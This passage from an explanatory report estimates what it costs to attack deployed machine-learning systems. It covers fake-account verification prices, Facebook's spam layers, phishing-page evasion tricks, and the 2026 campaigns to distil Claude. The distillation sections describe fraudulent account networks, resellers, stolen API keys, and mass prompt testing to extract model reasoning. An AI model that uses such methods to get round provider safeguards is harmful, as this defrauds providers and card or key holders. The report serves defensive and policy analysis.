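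University of Cambridge researchers track part of the price of an account: what vendors charge to pass the text-message check for a new account on more than 500 platforms. The university introduced their index in *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (December 2025). In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in Britain, $0.26 in the United States, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. Prices also differ by platform, from $0.08 for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

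The table applies the British and Japanese averages to the account counts above and to the counts that Feng and colleagues measured against the defence by Chen and colleagues. It excludes the cost of queries.

| Attack | Accounts per altered picture | At $0.10 each | At $4.93 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified attack, Chen and colleagues | 288 | $28.80 | $1,420 |
| Best adapted attack, Chen and colleagues | 97 | $9.70 | $478 |
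| RayS, Debenedetti and colleagues | 25 | $2.50 | $123 |
| Redesigned RayS, Debenedetti and colleagues | 12 | $1.20 | $59 |
| Most accounts, Feng and colleagues | 21 | $2.10 | $104 |
| Fewest accounts, Feng and colleagues | 2 | $0.20 | $9.86 |

At ten cents an account, the best attack by Chen and colleagues costs about $30 including queries, compared with $1,500 on a single account. The counts from Feng and colleagues are lower mainly because newer attacks send fewer queries and the defence reacts only after about 50 similar ones.

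A working account costs more than the index price. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If a buyer paid $0.26 for every attempt, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first vendor and at most $0.29 from the second. Some platforms also block the internet address after a failed registration, so the buyer may need a new one.

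### Identity checks at AI providers

According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, a new ChatGPT account needs no phone check, but a customer must pass one before creating a first API key. OpenAI limits each number to three such checks, according to another help page, *How many times can I use the same phone number*. In some cases, AI companies ask for more than a phone number.

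Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a physical identity document to use its advanced API models, according to Wallstreetcn's June 2026 report in Chinese, *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, so an attacker with one document would have to wait about 990 days to verify the last of 12 organisations. Verifying them faster would require other people's documents, and the Cambridge index gives no price for those.

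Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar check, which requires a physical government document and sometimes a live selfie. It usually takes less than five minutes, or about $4 of labour at $50 an hour. Users may have to pass it to use certain features or during routine checks. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), Anthropic said that a policy change in July 2026 concerned a small group of accounts it had flagged but not banned. An honest customer in that group would lose only a few minutes to the check, but someone with a false identity might lose the account.

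An account can also be worth more than its price. The security company Okta describes a reseller that offers Claude models at 5–15% of list price by using accounts with free credit, such as a $100 bonus from AWS. Access worth $1,200 at list price would then cost $60 to $180. If the provider closes one of these accounts, the reseller loses the remaining credit, but an attacker buying the access may lose nothing. Someone who opens an account directly and is banned in the first week could lose $100 in credit and pay 26 cents for a new phone check.

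### Where the weight comes from

Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that a flag costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary query on a social network. They call this an educated guess and derive it from published limits. If an account costs *A* and survives *v* flags or *n* ordinary queries, each flag costs *A*/*v* and each ordinary query *A*/*n*, so the weight is

(*A*/*v*) ÷ (*A*/*n*) = *n*/*v*

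At X's limit of 2,400 posts a day, an account can send 7,200 pictures in three days. If it survives seven flags, each flag counts as much as about 1,030 queries (7,200 / 7). The price of the account cancels out of this ratio.

The same ban rule gives a very different weight on a service that charges for queries. If accounts cost ten cents, each flag costs 1.4 cents, about ten times Google's price of 0.15 cents per label. At a weight of 10, the redesigned HopSkipJump attack costs about 100 times as much as the original. The redesign breaks even when each flag costs $5, which would require accounts to cost about $35.

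The need to replace accounts is only one possible reason for the weight. A flag may also lead someone to examine the attack and repair the weakness, which would end all future gains, as in Schechter and Smith's model of theft. If the account is under a real name, a flag may bring legal trouble.

Researchers mostly assume a weight for flagged queries because their experiments don't produce one. They usually attack models on their own machines, or services that expect forbidden pictures and don't punish customers for sending them, such as the commercial detector. Platforms publish little about their filters, and even the limit of five to ten violations on X is a guess. Salmani and colleagues therefore tested weights from 2 to infinity. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that every study report both total and flagged queries, so that readers can weigh them for the system they have in mind.

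## What attackers and practitioners report from deployed systems

Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, give a rare inside description of how Facebook dealt with spam in 2022. A spammer had to get past four layers of defence. The last was the content classifier, the only one that most research papers consider.

### Facebook's four layers

The first layer checks for automation and blocks scripts that send many requests in a short time. The second checks whether an account is fake, hijacked or using a stolen access token. The third monitors behaviour, such as how fast an account acts and how it interacts with other users. The fourth classifies the content itself, for example with a model that detects nudity.

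Each layer adds to the cost of a published post. Suppose a spammer's pictures always fool the content classifier, but each of the first three layers stops half the posts that reach it. Only one post in eight gets through, so if each post costs $1 to prepare, each published post costs $8. The real cost could be higher, because the layers share information. For example, an account that looks suspicious, but not enough to ban, may get a lower posting limit.

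Spammers also usually can't find out which layer blocked a post, and Facebook may respond to the same picture in different ways, such as by removing it, banning the account or doing nothing for a while. The attacks priced earlier assume that each answer is about the picture. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study, random wrong labels alone made copying a classifier about 40 times as expensive. A spammer who can't tell a rejected picture from a rejected account has a similar problem, and sending more queries makes a block by the first layer more likely.

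Apruzzese and colleagues argue that spammers can't avoid these layers by posting slowly and carefully, because a single post earns too little. If one post in 10,000 leads to a $20 sale, the average post earns 0.2 cents. A picture made with the three-cent attack on Google's image service would then have to appear in 15 posts just to pay for its queries, before any spending on accounts. A few patient spammers may still get past the third layer, but Facebook can accept that if they post little and the fourth layer catches some of them.

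### Phishing pages from July 2022

To find out what real attackers do, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then examined the logs of a security company that uses image classifiers to recognise phishing pages. In July 2022, the company's system could not confidently classify 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts.

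Two of the researchers checked whether each of these pages could be a deliberate attempt to fool the classifiers. They stopped after finding 100 such pages among about 4,600. If the remaining pages were similar, the full set contained about 200. The pages they discarded had confused the system for ordinary reasons, such as a new logo that was not in its training data.

| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
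|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one trick. Nearly all of these changes take a few minutes in an image or text editor. At $50 an hour, five minutes of work costs about $4, and a phisher can reuse the result on many pages.

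Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers would choose such tricks over methods that need more computing. But computing may be the smaller obstacle, since some of the attacks described earlier cost only a few cents per picture. Getting answers from this detector is much harder, because an attacker has to subscribe to the company's product, visit their own phishing page and wait to see whether it ends up on a blocklist. If each answer took a day, an attack with 19 queries in sequence would take 19 days.

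The researchers can't rule out that some attackers used gradients, because a blurred logo looks the same whether someone guessed that blurring would help or a program calculated it. They note that only the attacker could say for certain, although forensic methods may eventually help.

The evidence is also limited because the researchers looked only at pages the system was uncertain about. A very good attack would make the system confident that the page was harmless, so no analyst would see it. The review therefore shows that low-effort tricks are common among attacks that partly succeed, but attacks that take more effort could be more common among those that succeed completely.

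### The distillation campaigns disclosed in 2026

The public record of extraction attacks on deployed language models grew in 2026 because three American developers reported attempts to distil their models, that is, to train other models on their answers. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators about Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that makes the Qwen models, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered more companies and reported much larger numbers.

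The table lists Anthropic's figures. An exchange is one request and the model's answer.

| Disclosed | Company accused | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | – | over 150,000 | – |
| February | Moonshot | – | over 3.4 million | hundreds |
| February | MiniMax | – | over 13 million | – |
| June | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | nearly 29 million | about 25,000 |
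| September | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 on the busiest day |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | – |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

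The two counts for Alibaba overlap in time, so they can't be added, and they are hard to reconcile. If the June figure was complete, Alibaba must have sent at least 122 million exchanges in the eight weeks after June 5, or 2.2 million a day on average. That is possible, since Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day. But Anthropic may also have discovered later that more of the earlier traffic came from Alibaba.

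DeepSeek's count rose even more steeply. Interconnects expected 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect, but the September figure is 80 times that and covers only two weeks, so that judgement may not hold for the later campaign.

OpenAI made similar accusations in a February memo to a House of Representatives committee. The company said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" for getting around its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes the memo as saying that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically, and that accounts linked to them had used other companies' routing services to hide where requests came from.

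Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives a much smaller count, describing one campaign of over 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google says it recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning. In written testimony to the House committee, Mahmood cited the report as evidence that American companies had accused Chinese ones, but the report names no company and attributes such attacks to researchers and businesses around the world.

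Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba, one of the accused companies, did not immediately answer a request for comment. The News reported that DeepSeek, also accused, and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo.

The numbers come almost entirely from the companies that made the accusations. Anthropic says it identified the February campaigns from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It also used the disclosure to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. That policy interest is a reason to want outside confirmation of the counts, though it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

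In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) make the same general accusation and name six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. But some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies state that DeepSeek copied from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 first appeared.

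### Estimating the bill at list price

Anthropic discloses the number of exchanges but bills by the token, so any dollar figure depends on the average length of an exchange. NSA, CISA and FBI refer to "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests roughly a thousand tokens per exchange but is also consistent with several thousand. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Coding agents, which many of the campaigns targeted, tend to produce long exchanges because each request includes the earlier work again.

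The next table uses three lengths and the November 2026 price of Claude Fable 5.2, which is $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens:

- A short exchange has 500 input and 500 output tokens and costs 2.4 cents.
- A medium one has 8,000 input and 2,000 output tokens and costs 14.4 cents.
- A long one has 20,000 input and 5,000 output tokens and costs 36 cents.

| Company accused | Exchanges | Short | Medium | Long |
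|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | $3.6 million | $21.7 million | $54.4 million |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | $550,000 | $3.3 million | $8.3 million |
| MiniMax, disclosed in February | 13 million | $310,000 | $1.9 million | $4.7 million |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | $290,000 | $1.7 million | $4.4 million |
| Zhipu, 17 days | 3.4 million | $82,000 | $490,000 | $1.2 million |
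| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | $9,600 | $58,000 | $144,000 |

The highest estimate in each row is 15 times the lowest, and both depend on a stand-in price. Most of the traffic went to various Opus models, which have their own prices. If those prices were half the stand-in price, every amount in the table would fall by half.

The bill also depends on the mix of tokens. The campaigns often tried to make Claude write out its reasoning, which lengthens the output. If half the tokens in a long exchange were output, the exchange would cost 60 cents and Alibaba's bill would be $91 million. Caching would lower the bill. If 90% of the input were cached at the rate OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the same list prices, a long exchange would cost 22 cents and the bill would be $34 million.

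Google's campaign would have cost far less. At the August 2026 price of Gemini 3.1 Pro, 100,000 exchanges cost $700 if short and $10,000 if long.

Alibaba's count seems high for distillation alone. Even short exchanges would add up to 151 billion tokens, about 38 times the 4 billion that Epoch AI considers enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic reports that distillation can improve a model greatly with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The counts may be high partly because the companies also used Claude for other work. According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used it to build its training software, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already extracted. Dividing the bill by the number of exchanges therefore doesn't give the price of a training example.

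Anthropic describes how one company prepared for a large campaign by sending Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different method to try to make it reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the company used the successful ones in the campaign. At list price, the test would have cost between about $290 and $4,300. Spread over a million later exchanges, this fixed cost would add less than half a cent to each.

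A model's published training cost can also leave out the cost of answers collected from other models. NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the data the company obtained through distillation. If DeepSeek collected as much data for that model as Anthropic says it collected in two weeks of July 2026, the data would have cost between 5% and 78% of the published figure at the prices above.

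### Why an attacker may pay less

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the accused companies could not have paid the list price through their own accounts. They mostly went through resellers known as "transfer stations", which open large numbers of accounts under false identities. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' requests.

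According to Anthropic, these resellers pay with fake or stolen credit cards and use API keys stolen from other customers. The owner of a stolen key is billed for the tokens, and the attacker pays only what it cost to steal or buy the key. With a stolen card, the cardholder, the bank or Anthropic bears the loss, depending on who notices and when. The list price of the tokens therefore measures someone's loss and is a poor estimate of what the attacker spends.

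Free credit can lower an attacker's bill without theft from other customers. If each of the 25,000 accounts in the June disclosure had received a $100 bonus like the one Okta describes, the credit would have totaled $2.5 million. That would have covered all 29 million exchanges if they were short, or about 60% of the bill if they were of medium length. Anthropic has tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which it calls the most common routes for fraudulent accounts.

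Subscriptions offer another discount. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that the Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If a team uses a $200 monthly subscription for work that would cost $2,000 at list price, it pays 10% of that price. The agencies advise providers to compare what an account pays with what it uses, and to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage.

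Okta's reseller charged 5–15% of list price. At those rates, the estimate of $3.6 million to $54.4 million for Alibaba would fall to between $180,000 and $8.2 million. The high end would then be about 45 times the low end, up from 15 times. One reseller's offer also may not be typical of a market that handles millions of requests a day.

Resellers may be able to charge so little partly because they also earn money from their customers' conversations. Anthropic says some of them save these conversations and sell them to AI developers. SenseTime, another Chinese company, is said to have bought such transcripts. A buyer of transcripts pays Anthropic nothing, and the seller can sell the same conversation to several buyers, so the number of queries and the token price don't determine what the buyer pays. MiniMax allegedly set up its own reseller through a shell company. If so, the reseller's customers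 paid MiniMax for the access that produced its training data.

Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of a similar arrangement, in which they secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot's customers thought the answers came from its Kimi models. Over ten days, Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests, which would cost about $43,000 at the medium length. If the customers paid Moonshot a quarter of Claude's price, its net cost would be about $32,000. The customers also supplied realistic prompts that an attacker would otherwise have to write or buy.

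Accounts were probably a small part of the cost in most of the campaigns. A US phone check costs $0.26 on average in the Cambridge index, so the 25,000 accounts in the June disclosure would cost $6,500, less than 1% of the lowest token bill for the same exchanges. Moonshot's relay may be an exception. Most of its 5,380 accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, and at the Japanese average of $4.93 they would cost up to $26,500, while its almost 300,000 requests would cost only $7,200 if they were short. But Moonshot probably shared the cost of these accounts, because such networks serve many customers. For example, some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

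Some expenses push the real cost up again. The attackers need engineers to run the campaign, and they lose unused credit when a provider closes an account. They may also pay for useless answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If a third of the answers are spoiled, each good one costs 50% more, plus the cost of identifying the spoiled ones.

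Stronger defences can also send an attacker to another model. Anthropic says that Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up after the safeguards made the results worse. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they considered the safeguards weaker. Schechter's cost to break would predict this behaviour. When an attacker can use any of several models, the easiest one determines the cost, so improving a single model may make its provider more secure without making the attacker's goal much more expensive.

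### Attacks that nobody reports

Public records cover only the attacks that someone detected and chose to disclose. Anthropic caught DeepSeek's first campaign partly because the accounts involved shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. A company that avoided these mistakes might not appear in the figures.

When careful campaigns are detected less often than crude ones, the average cost of detected campaigns can fall far below the true average. Suppose 100 attackers each spend $1,000 on a crude campaign and another 100 each spend $10,000 on a careful one. The provider detects 90 of the crude campaigns and ten of the careful ones. The detected campaigns cost $1,900 on average, while the true average is $5,500. Crude campaigns also make up 90% of the detected cases, although they are only half of all campaigns.

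Better detection can also look like an increase in attacks. Anthropic strengthened its software for recognising distillation in 2026, so part of the growth between February and September may be traffic it would have missed before. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that it saw no direct attacks on leading models by government-backed hackers in 2025, but it may have missed some because such groups are often good at hiding.

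Private losses are even harder to count, because a bank whose fraud filter has failed, or a firm whose classifier a competitor has copied, may have good reasons to keep quiet. Even the security company that let Apruzzese and colleagues study its phishing logs was not named. Language-model developers have more to gain from publicity, since their disclosures can influence policy and embarrass rivals. This may be one reason so much of the field evidence on extraction is about distillation.

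### What researchers assume and what practitioners see

Research rarely fills this gap, according to an audit by Apruzzese and colleagues. They selected 88 papers on attacks and defences from the 1,549 that the four security conferences had published. Of the 88, 57% tried to measure cost, 16% discussed it without measuring it, and 27% did not mention it.

The 57% is generous because it includes any paper that counted queries or measured how much a defence reduces accuracy. The researchers highlight only three examples of attacks priced in money, including the projector attack by Lovisotto and colleagues and the copying of image services in *CloudLeak*. The share of papers that measured cost in some way rose from less than 30% in 2019 to more than 60% in 2020 and 2021.

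The papers also concentrate on targets unlike those in the field cases. Of the 88 papers, 63% used images and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers have an obvious way to make money. Only 20% included an experiment on a real system. Most published figures for the cost of evasion therefore cover only fooling a single image model, and exclude the accounts, automation and waiting involved in spamming Facebook or phishing.

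A survey of practitioners suggests that the query counts may be unrealistic too. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners about who could access their models and data, and compared the answers with the assumptions behind six common types of attack. All six were possible in practice, but research tended to give the attacker too much access. Many studies of black-box evasion and model copying assumed more queries than an attacker could realistically send.

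A limit on queries can matter more than their price. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, the label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues, which used 2.7 million queries, would take more than seven years. The newer attack that needed 19 queries could finish in a day. Grosse and colleagues also warn that some attacks need few queries and that companies still need to defend against them.

They also found that companies usually either let people both query a model and see its answers or let them do neither. Where outsiders have no access, multiplying the number of queries by a list price doesn't measure what an attack costs. The attacker first has to become a customer, bribe an employee or break in, and that step may cost more than everything after it.

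Attacks on deployed systems may need fewer queries than attacks in research, because real data sets often have fewer features and fewer features usually mean fewer queries. Some attackers need no queries. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study of mobile apps in which 41% of the apps that used machine learning did not protect their models, so anyone who downloaded such an app could take the model from the file.

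Grosse and colleagues did not survey a random sample. They recruited unpaid participants through personal contacts, social media and online groups for AI professionals, and each participant described a single project. People who volunteer for a questionnaire that includes security questions may be more careful than average, so other companies' models could be easier to reach. However, the researchers found no sign that knowledge of AI security affected how much access a project allowed.
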